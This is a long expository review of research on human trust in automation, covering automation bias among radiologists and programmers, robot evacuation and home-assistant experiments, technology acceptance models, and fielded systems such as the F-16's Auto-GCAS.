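The most influential explanation of these results comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments on complacency and automation bias. They argued that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have to divide their attention between manual tasks and an automated one. They usually favor the manual tasks, since nobody else will do them. For example, a pilot who stops steering sees the effect immediately, but can usually stop watching a reliable fuel monitor without seeing any effect.

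The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals. Instructions and training didn't prevent it, although training that exposes people to automation failures may work better than most.

Eye-tracking studies support the attention account. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which operators who missed the automation's failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. But people can apparently look at a display without thinking about what it shows. When two teams put the automated task in the centre of the screen, where operators could hardly avoid seeing it, complacency persisted.

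*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that had measured eye movements and the three kinds of trust in Lee and See's framework. People with more trust in the system's performance looked at the automated task less often. Trust based on how the system works, or on why its designers built it, was not related to how often they looked. This makes sense, because knowing why a system was built doesn't tell people how often it will fail.

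### Following a system that is wrong

An experiment from the late 1990s suggests that complacency does not come only from overestimating a system, so correcting people's beliefs about its performance may not cure it. In the experiment, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they responded to events on a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students who had the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

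| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed almost none. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

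Yet these students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Despite the attention they saved, they steered no more accurately than students without the aid and found the task just as hard. People can therefore check an aid too little even when they underestimate it.

The aid was still useful overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about 6 fewer on the 12 events it got wrong. To cancel the benefit, the errors it caused would have had to be about 1.8 times as harmful as the errors it prevented. They might well be in a real cockpit, but the students in the study were taking part for course credit and had little to lose from either kind of error.

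Professionals are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

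| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists' results are about what one would expect if they had accepted four in five of the AI's suggestions, right or wrong. The very experienced radiologists accepted a similar share of the right suggestions but at most 55% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. When the AI suggested a more suspicious category than the correct one, the inexperienced radiologists were also more biased towards it than the other two groups were.

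If these percentages apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of them right and the very experienced ones about 71%. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as someone who always copied the AI.

This experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and that its error rate makes the figures hard to apply to real practice. The AI was wrong 30% of the time, so it only seemed almost always right during the first ten cases. The radiologists also had suggestions for every image, so the results don't show how many they would have got right alone.

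*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false AI findings as unremarkable when they read them alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's findings. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Extensive experience seems to have fully protected readers from being misled by the AI, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

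### Doctors using newer AI systems

Some recent studies of doctors report much less automation bias than Dratsch and colleagues did, partly because they count it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed their minds to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these and overturned a correct judgement in 38. The paper reports the rate of automation bias as 7% (38 of 560). Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

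*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports far less harm in a trial of an AI system that diagnoses lung disease from tissue samples. Accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 observations (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The AI improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

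These percentages are shares of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. Suppose one AI is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors follow 50% of its errors, while another is wrong in 20% of cases and doctors follow 5% of its errors. Both would mislead doctors in 1% of all cases, but doctors using the first would be ten times as likely to follow a given error. A low rate of harm is good for patients, but it doesn't show that doctors are checking the AI's answers carefully.

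AI can improve people's accuracy and still lead them to rely on it when it is wrong, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without AI. According to the review, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

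Doctors don't always seem to copy AI when they use it in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for some doctors. A classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper treats this as strong evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. It is weaker evidence that they would have caught its errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors mostly reached the same conclusions.

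### Programmers and coding agents

Programmers now face the same problem with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and test code with little supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and some had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily recognised faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Many had looked for problems using generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

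These participants failed differently from people who look away, because they were still taking part and felt that they were paying attention. Measures such as the number of checks or the time spent looking at the code could therefore overstate how well people supervise an agent.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked important work carefully and let unimportant work through. Some knew they were doing this, while others realised only after something went wrong. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

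A rare failure may make people more careful only for a while. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), 20 people rated their trust in an automated car as it drove them in a simulator. Their trust fell after the car failed, but it was rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended, and it kept rising while the car worked properly. If people check a system less when they trust it more, they will check less again as their trust recovers.

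*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests for complacency using records of real work. It covers 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months of 2025, of code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such changes. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
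|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Smaller changes might have been easier to approve, but the changes didn't get smaller. Yu and colleagues concluded that reviewers had probably got into the habit of approving agents' code with less inspection, partly because of a growing workload.

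Yu and colleagues' main evidence for this is that the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But this would also happen if the agents' code had improved, since reviewers would find fewer problems to comment on. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. The results show that people changed how they reviewed, but not whether they missed more defects.

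People who approve fewer of a system's individual steps may also supervise it more actively. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without asking for permission but also interrupted it more often. They may have learned that watching for signs of trouble is a better use of their attention than approving every step.

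### When is it reasonable to check less?

Checking a reliable system less is often sensible. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that shifting attention to manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the automation is highly reliable. People are complacent only if they check less than they should, so some researchers argue that experimenters should compare people's rate of checking to an optimal rate instead of inferring complacency from a missed failure, since even someone who checks at the optimal rate will miss some failures.

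The optimal rate depends on what a check costs, how likely it is to find an error and how much harm that error would do. A check is worthwhile if:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose a clerk supervises a program that pays invoices. Checking an invoice takes £1 of her time and catches 80% of errors. If the program makes an error in one invoice in 1,000, and a missed error costs £500, a check saves an average of 40p (0.001 × 0.8 × £500). That is less than the £1 the check costs, so she should let the invoice through. The table shows how much a check would save in other cases.

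| Program's error rate | A missed error costs £500 | A missed error costs £50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £4.00 | £400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £0.40 | £40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £0.004 | £0.40 |

If the program improves from one error in 100 to one in 1,000, it becomes reasonable to stop checking the £500 invoices, but checking the £50,000 ones would still save 40 times what it costs. A clerk who judged only by the program's record would make the expensive mistake of treating both kinds of invoice alike. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed seem to have understood this, since they said they checked more when the stakes were higher.

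When a system improves, fewer errors can get through even if people check its work less. With one error in 100, the program makes 100 errors in 10,000 invoices, and a clerk who checks every invoice misses 20 of them. With one error in 1,000, it makes only 10, so fewer get through even if she checks nothing. After a smaller improvement, more errors can get through. If the program makes 50 errors and the clerk becomes so inattentive that she catches only half of them, 25 get through. The experiments on complacency mostly report the share of failures that people catch, which can fall even when fewer errors get through overall.

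This defence of checking less works only if people respond to the right things, and they often don't. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Many of the programmers who missed silent defects thought they had checked well enough, rather than deciding that a thorough check wasn't worth the effort. The person who saves time by skipping a check may also not be the one harmed by a mistake. If a busy doctor skips a check and the AI was wrong, the patient suffers.

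People who stop checking also stop learning how well the system performs. If an update to the invoice program raised its error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, checking the £500 invoices would become worthwhile again, but a clerk who never checked would have no way of knowing. Checking one invoice in 20 at random would cost her an average of 5p per invoice. She would catch about one error in every 2,500 invoices, compared with one in every 25,000 before the update. In an office that pays 500 invoices a day, she would probably find the first error after the update within a week or two.

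## Do people trust robots for the same reasons?

Most of the systems described so far give a warning or a recommendation and let a person decide what to do. A robot physically acts on its surroundings, so its errors can break things and hurt people. It can also approach someone and ask for something. People still judge robots by how well they work, but in several experiments those judgements had little effect on what people did.

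### What a body and physical risk add

In *Trust*, Law and Scheutz (2019) reviewed 33 papers on trust in robots and divided that trust into two kinds. Performance-based trust is the expectation that a robot will do its task well without supervision, and relation-based trust is the expectation that it will be a sincere and ethical social partner. For example, a nursing home might trust a robot to keep its residents company but not to sort their pills.

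Physical risk makes errors more serious. Law and Scheutz describe an experiment by Pedersen and colleagues (2018) in which people rode in a simulated self-driving car and could take over the driving. Those who expected a small electric shock if the car crashed took over more often and said they did so because they didn't trust the car, although it drove no worse for them than for anyone else. Someone who thinks a car has a 2% chance of crashing may accept that in a game but not when a crash will hurt. People may therefore say they distrust a machine because the risk has increased, even though their opinion of how well it works hasn't changed.

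Seeing a robot do damage can also change how people treat it. In an experiment with a real robot that packed groceries, people helped the robot with its failures about 81% of the time, but only about 60% of the time if they had already seen it damage something or behave in a threatening way.

People can also prefer a robot because a task is dangerous. Law and Scheutz cite research by Sanders and colleagues (2019) in which people chose a robot over a human for a dangerous task, but a human for a menial one. Lewis, Sycara and Walker suggest in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) that a soldier may send a robot to dispose of a bomb however confident she is in her own skill. Suppose she would succeed 95% of the time and the robot 80%. If she only compared her trust in the robot with her self-confidence, she would do the job herself. But she could die if she failed, while the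 robot's failure may only destroy a machine, so she has good reason to send the robot.

A robot's looks and movements also affect how competent people think it is. Lewis and colleagues cite a finding by Kiesler and Goetz that people rated more human-looking robots as more reliable. However, *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies and found tentative evidence that children trust the competence of more human-like robots less. Like the length of a chatbot's explanation, a robot's appearance is a poor guide to its performance.

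People can also misjudge a robot when they watch it work, although watching should be a better guide. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) used virtual reality to show people a robot sorting objects into two groups. The participants had trouble noticing and understanding changes in its reliability.

### Supervising a robot that starts to fail

Munjal Desai, Holly Yanco and their colleagues studied changes in reliability with a real robot that people operated remotely. The robot travelled through a course of boxes labelled with directions. Operators could read the labels through its camera, and the robot supposedly read a code beside them. Operators could let the robot steer itself or take more control. When it steered itself, it followed a preset route that included some wrong turns, so it seemed to have misread a code. Operators also had other tasks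 to do, and their pay depended on their speed, collisions, wrong turns and performance on those tasks.

In the team's first experiment, people rated their trust only after each run. According to Lewis and colleagues, trust fell most when the robot became unreliable in the middle or towards the end of the run. That could mean that people forgive early failures, or only that they have got over them by the time they rate their trust.

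In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) asked people to report changes in their trust by pressing buttons during the run. Trust showed inertia, meaning it was slow to follow changes in the robot's performance. Early failures lowered trust, but the later questionnaires did not show the loss. Suppose an operator's trust falls from 8 to 5 in the third minute of a 15-minute run and is back at 8 by the tenth. A questionnaire at the end would show no loss, although she trusted the robot less for almost half the run. It would show the loss if the same fall came in the thirteenth minute.

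The experiment was small. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco reports 12 participants in the basic version and 16 in a version that also displayed how confident the robot was. The evidence that early failures affect trust differently from later ones is therefore stronger than any estimate of the size of the difference.

People's decisions to take over did not depend only on the robot's errors. In the first experiment, a recorded message announced each wrong turn and its penalty. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues counted how often operators raised or lowered the robot's level of autonomy, and how many of those changes followed from a warning.

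| When the robot became unreliable | Changes of autonomy level | Changes prompted by a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
| In the middle | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
| Late in the run | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

Only 39 of the 400 changes followed from a warning. Operators may have been planning ahead, for example by taking control before a difficult turn. Kaniarasu and colleagues also concluded that people took longer to recognise a drop in reliability near the start, when they had little experience of how the robot normally behaved.

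Among people who did respond to warnings, those who let more warnings accumulate trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but left it in full control more of the time (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of working. A simpler possibility is that people who left the robot in control gave it more chances to go wrong, so they heard more warnings and lost more trust. The experimenters had also made the work so demanding that people needed the robot's autonomy to finish in time, so an operator could distrust the robot and still have little choice but to use it.

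According to Yanco, people who were shown the robot's confidence chose better moments to take control, but they also switched control more often and had a higher workload. Their trust did not differ, though with only eight people for each type of display, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. According to a summary of the whole project on Grantome, a database of research grants, such feedback can improve trust, and operators trusted the robot more when they knew less about what was happening around it, perhaps because they saw fewer of its mistakes.

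Apart from the wheels, there is little here that earlier experiments with other automation had not already shown.

### Following a robot that has already failed

The results were very different when a robot guided people through a building. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, mostly college students, did not know what the research was about. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a meeting room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

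While each volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

In the main experiment, all 26 people followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 took part in small follow-up studies of different failures. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that, overall, 27 of the 29 people who had seen a failure followed the robot or stood by it, as did all 13 who hadn't. An article in R&D World gives slightly different numbers, with 37 people following the robot, two waiting with it and three leaving by the marked exit.

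These samples are small, but they rule out a large effect of the earlier mistakes. If a quarter of people would refuse to follow a robot that had navigated badly, there would be only about a 2% chance of all 13 participants in the main experiment following it. A smaller effect is still possible.

The same team had found a large effect in online simulations. Wagner and colleagues describe experiments in which people could choose to have a robot guide them through a maze. When the task was to escape a building before time ran out, decisions to follow the robot fell by 50% after one bad performance. When only a bonus of up to $1 was at stake, they fell by 30%. People with money at stake often said they no longer trusted the robot but used it anyway because they thought it was better than no guidance.

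That reason doesn't apply as well to the real building, where people had exit signs and knew the way they had come in. The difference in how people made the choice may matter more. In the simulations, the experimenters asked people whether they wanted the robot's help, which gave them a reason to think about its record. In the smoky hallway, the robot was already pointing the way, and nobody asked people whether they wanted its help.

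The volunteers may also not have believed they were in danger. Wagner and colleagues report that several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, while others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* gives other explanations from the researchers. The students may have been unusually trusting of technology, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. If they followed it to complete the study, their behaviour shows obedience to the experimenters rather than trust in the robot. But some people also followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken, which obedience doesn't easily explain.

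The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Many participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody could have programmed it to mislead people. If so, participants cared about the robot's performance but thought its earlier mistakes were irrelevant. A robot built for emergencies might be bad at finding meeting rooms and still know the best way out of a fire. Most participants had noticed the earlier mistake, so inattention isn't a good explanation.

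Errors during the emergency had more effect, although some people still followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture. This difference suggests that the volunteers were not just obeying, since pure obedience would not depend on when the robot made its mistakes. The experiment did not compare the robot with a human guide or a plain sign that had also sent people the wrong way, so it can't show whether people trust robots too much in emergencies or follow any directions they are given.

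The study also shows a problem with asking people about trust after they have acted. When the researchers asked the volunteers whether they trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they did. They may have inferred their trust from their behaviour rather than reported what caused it.

### Unusual requests from a home robot

A year earlier, in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) studied how people responded to a robot's requests when there was no emergency. Forty people visited a house with a companion robot that either worked properly or behaved erratically. The robot then made some odd requests, such as asking them to throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant.

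The faults made people rate the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but did not substantially affect whether they did what it asked. That depended more on the request, particularly on whether they could undo the result.

These people may still have taken the robot's performance into account. Erratic movement is some evidence that a robot will drop a cup, but much weaker evidence about whether its owner wants the letters thrown away. They were also guests in someone else's house and taking part in an experiment, and may have assumed that the researchers would not let them do any real harm. The experiment shows that people will comply with a robot they consider faulty, but not that they would rely on the same robot to carry a hot drink.

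### What the 2024 meta-analysis measured

*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) appears to give performance a bigger role. It covers 21 robot studies published between 2011 and 2020, grouped by what made participants vulnerable. The effects below are standardised differences in trust, with four extreme results removed.

| What made people vulnerable | Average effect | Studies |
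|---|---|---|
| Depending on a robot of uncertain competence | 0.49 | 7 |
| Giving it personal information | 0.26 | 4 |
| Playing games with money | 0.26 | 5 |
| Being close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 | 3 |

Only the first effect was clearly above zero, and McKenna and colleagues concluded that designers who want to build trust should focus on performance. But the four effects did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.53), so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

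A more serious problem is that the studies in the first group mostly compared things other than how well a robot performed: different voices and kinds of gaze, a robot versus a tablet, and robots that made neutral comments versus robots that expressed vulnerability. The clearest comparison of performance, between a robot algorithm that learned and one that didn't, had an enormous effect (3.03), but McKenna and colleagues removed it as an outlier. The remaining results show that designers can raise trust when people are unsure how competent a robot is, but they don't show that better performance raises it.

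The evidence on large robots is even thinner. The average effect is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.29, so the true effect could be anything from moderately negative to fairly large and positive. Two of the four results removed as extreme also came from this group, and both were negative (−0.59 and −0.99). For good ethical reasons, researchers rarely expose participants to real physical danger, so they have studied this risk the least, even though it most clearly separates robots from other machines.

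### Repairing trust after a failure

A robot that fails can try to regain trust by apologising, explaining what went wrong, promising to do better or working properly from then on. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested apologies, promises and additional reasons to trust the robot in a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. All three could persuade people to follow the robot again, but only if the robot used them when it next asked for trust, rather than immediately after the mistake.

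The effect of timing makes sense if people need the message when they are deciding whether to follow the robot. They may forget an apology made in the corridor, or it may just draw their attention to the error. The same apology during the emergency gives them a reason to discount the error as they decide.

In the model of trust as a tally of successes and failures, a convincing explanation might speed up recovery after a failure, but the robot would still need more successes to fully restore trust. Suppose a user starts with 8 for successes and 2 for failures, so trust is 0.80. If a new failure counts as 3, trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62, and the robot needs 12 successes in a row to bring it back to 0.80. If an explanation persuades the user to count the failure as only 1, trust falls to 8/11, or 0.73, and the robot needs four.

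Repeated failures should make such messages less convincing, because each new error is evidence that the last promise was not kept. Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested this in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, in which 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

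More recent research looks at both a robot's failures and what it does afterwards. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* reports that people's perceptions of a robot they work with depend on the type and order of its failures and on whether it shows awareness of them. *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, by Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, sorts failures by type and by their effect on trust. A robot that drops an object because its grip is weak needs a different explanation, and probably a different repair, from one that picks up the wrong object because it misunderstood an instruction.

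Keeping people's trust may be easier than repairing it. In one 2024 experiment, a robot's unexpected deviation lowered trust when people had little information about what it was doing, but trust stayed stable when the robot was more transparent. People who understand a deviation may not see it as a failure.

Good performance still matters for trust in robots. Law and Scheutz describe an experiment by Xu and Howard (2018) in which people trusted a robot less, and accepted fewer of its suggestions, when its first answer was obviously wrong than when it was right. In another, by Byrne and Marín (2018), trust rose most when the robot and the person completed a task together. A robot that asks for help with something it can't do may therefore lose less trust than one that tries and fails. But a skilful apology from a robot that hasn't improved would only lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't.

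### Do robots need a separate account of trust?

People who supervise a robot or give it tasks seem to trust it for the same reasons they trust other automation. Their trust falls after failures and recovers slowly, and they sometimes use a robot they distrust because they are busy. In an experiment with human and robot teammates, people trusted the robot less at first, but a mistake by the human lowered trust more sharply and left it further below its starting level. This resembles the pattern with other automation, where trust that starts higher falls further.

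The existing account needs to include the consequences of failure, since a person may reject a capable robot that could injure them or choose a mediocre one that spares them an injury. It also needs to cover how people respond to robots as social partners. For example, whether someone tells a robot a secret depends on what they think it will do with the information. Law and Scheutz describe experiments in which a robot's voice, facial expression or attitude to work affected trust even though it performed its task no better.

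The evacuation and home experiments give more reason to be cautious in interpreting behaviour than to develop a new theory of trust. When a robot asks people to do something, they may comply because they believe it is competent, because they want to be polite or because they think the experimenter expects it. A researcher who counts only how many people comply can't tell these reasons apart. The same problem would arise if a faulty computer screen, rather than a robot, had told participants in the home experiment to pour juice on the plant.

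## Do better systems win wider use outside the laboratory?

In an experiment, the researchers supply the system and ask people to work with it. Outside the laboratory, someone has to pay for a system, install it and keep choosing it over the alternatives. That person often isn't the user. For example, a hospital buys the software its doctors use, and an air force decides what goes into its pilots' aircraft. A good system can therefore spread among people who distrust it, or fail to reach people who would trust it.

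### Predicting who will use a system

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, is the best-known attempt to predict whether people will take up a new system. It bases the prediction on perceived usefulness, which is how much a person thinks the system would help them do their job, and perceived ease of use, which is how little effort they think it would take. Both beliefs strengthen the intention to use the system, and a system that seems easy to use also tends to seem more useful.

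A successor from 2003, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), adds social influence, which also correlates with trust, and "facilitating conditions", such as training, technical support and a computer that can run the software. In UTAUT, usefulness, ease of use and social influence affect people's intention to use a technology. Intention and facilitating conditions then affect their actual use of it.

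A strong link between usefulness and use doesn't show that a more accurate product will sell better, because usefulness is close to perceived performance but not the same. A program that translates Finnish perfectly is no use to someone who never reads Finnish, and a mediocre spelling checker may save a poor speller an hour a week.

Many studies based on these models ask people what they intend to do but do not measure whether they do it. Stating an intention takes no effort, so it is weaker evidence than use. Suppose usefulness has a correlation of 0.6 with intention, and intention has a correlation of 0.5 with use. If usefulness affects use only through intention, its correlation with use is 0.3. Usefulness would then explain 36% of the variation in intention but only 9% of the variation in use. People also use systems they would never have chosen, such as an employer's expenses software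 when it is the only way to get reimbursed.

### Capable AI and reliable AI

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. Each study compared people's acceptance of an AI system with their acceptance of a human doing the same task. On average, people accepted the AI slightly less (d = −0.15). The table shows how some features of the AI changed this difference when the analysis controlled for its other features and those of the task, users and study.

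| Feature of the AI | Effect on acceptance (d) | Effect sizes with this feature |
|---|---|---|
| More capable than humans at the task | 0.48 | 21 |
| General-purpose, not specialised | 0.28 | 37 |
| Users know what data it uses | 0.14 | 76 |
| Reliable, with few errors | −0.08 | 78 |
| Acts on its own instead of advising | −0.34 | 153 |
| Looks or talks like a human | −0.38 | 18 |

Capability had the largest effect, while reliability had no significant effect. This is odd, because an AI that makes few errors should seem capable. The difference could arise partly because the analysis separates the two, so the figure for reliability describes AI that makes few errors but isn't known to be better than a person. But reliability also had almost no effect when Li and colleagues analysed it alone (0.05).

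A likelier explanation is that participants were always comparing the AI with a human. If they assumed that the human was reliable too, a reliable AI offered nothing extra. People may judge a system mainly by whether it is better than the alternative, much as operators in the milk plant compared their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves.

The figure for capability is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on 21 effect sizes and falls to 0.26 when the analysis leaves out the other features. It describes AI that people believed was better than a human, so it is evidence about perceived performance. Li and colleagues advise companies that improving an AI's capability and communicating its advantages raises acceptance by about 13%. This is a difference in how people score AI, not in the number of customers. Someone judging a highly capable AI would give a higher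 score than someone judging another AI about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Li and colleagues also found that acceptance was 0.27 lower in measures of behaviour than in measures of attitudes, though only after adjusting for other differences between the studies. Their "behaviour" includes stated intentions, so acceptance measured by actual use could be lower still. Only 7 of the 287 effect sizes came from real-world settings. The estimated difference between real and hypothetical settings is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, so these studies can't show whether the findings apply to everyday use.

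Four cases from outside the laboratory differ in who makes the decision and what people would do without the system.

| System | Who decides whether to use it | The main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Armed military robot | Commanders and soldiers | Soldiers do the job themselves |
| Automatic collision avoidance | The air force installs it, and pilots can switch it off | The pilot pulls up |
| Driverless taxi | The passenger | A taxi with a driver, a bus or one's own car |
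| AI coding tool | The programmer or the employer | Writing the code by hand |

### An armed robot that stayed unused

Of the four, the armed robot SWORDS, which Hancock and colleagues call SWORD, seems to be the simplest example of poor performance preventing use. Soldiers in Iraq never used it in the field because its unexpected movements had made them distrust it. The Army had already paid for the robots and shipped them, so price can't explain the soldiers' decision.

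However, the alternatives to using a robot probably mattered. A bomb disposal team without a robot has to send a person to the bomb, so even a flawed robot is welcome, whereas soldiers without an armed robot can fight as they did before. An armed robot could also do unusual harm if it malfunctioned. A lurch once in 500 hours is a nuisance in a camera robot but dangerous in one carrying a gun.

The story, which Hancock and colleagues took from a 2010 paper by Ogreten and colleagues, includes no measurements of trust or count of malfunctions. Commanders may have kept the robots out of action regardless of what the soldiers thought. Although Hancock and colleagues describe the system as "fully operational", a robot that moves unexpectedly isn't performing well. If the account is right, the soldiers' distrust was reasonable, and the case doesn't show people rejecting a machine that worked well.

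### Taking control from fighter pilots

There is much more evidence about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which the US Air Force uses in its F-16 fighters. A pilot who passes out in a tight turn, or loses track of which way is up, can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. When a crash is imminent, Auto-GCAS takes control, levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not act on.

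Engineers had been developing the system since at least 1983, but the Air Force didn't put it into regular service until September 2014. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reports that it met "fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite its potential to save lives. The delay also had a technical cause. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes that the system already worked in a prototype F-16 in the 1980s, but data storage was not yet good enough for ordinary aircraft.

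By autumn 2010, the system had pulled up automatically 1,670 times in tests without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters. A system with that record probably fails less than 0.2% of the time under the same conditions. The system still didn't enter service for another four years, so its good performance wasn't enough to bring immediate use.

Money also helped persuade the Air Force. NLR reports that the savings from fewer accidents finally convinced the Pentagon, and Air Combat Command cites an estimate that every dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. These savings are hard to separate from performance, because the system saves money only if it prevents crashes. However, the pilots who would have to give up control of the aircraft did not make these calculations.

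Installing the system didn't guarantee that pilots would use it, because they can switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked avoiding the ground third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. To find out when an automatic pull-up would annoy pilots, the designers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. If pilots always pull up at least two seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground, the system can take over within those two seconds without interrupting anything a pilot would choose to do. The designers call this interval the nuisance budget.

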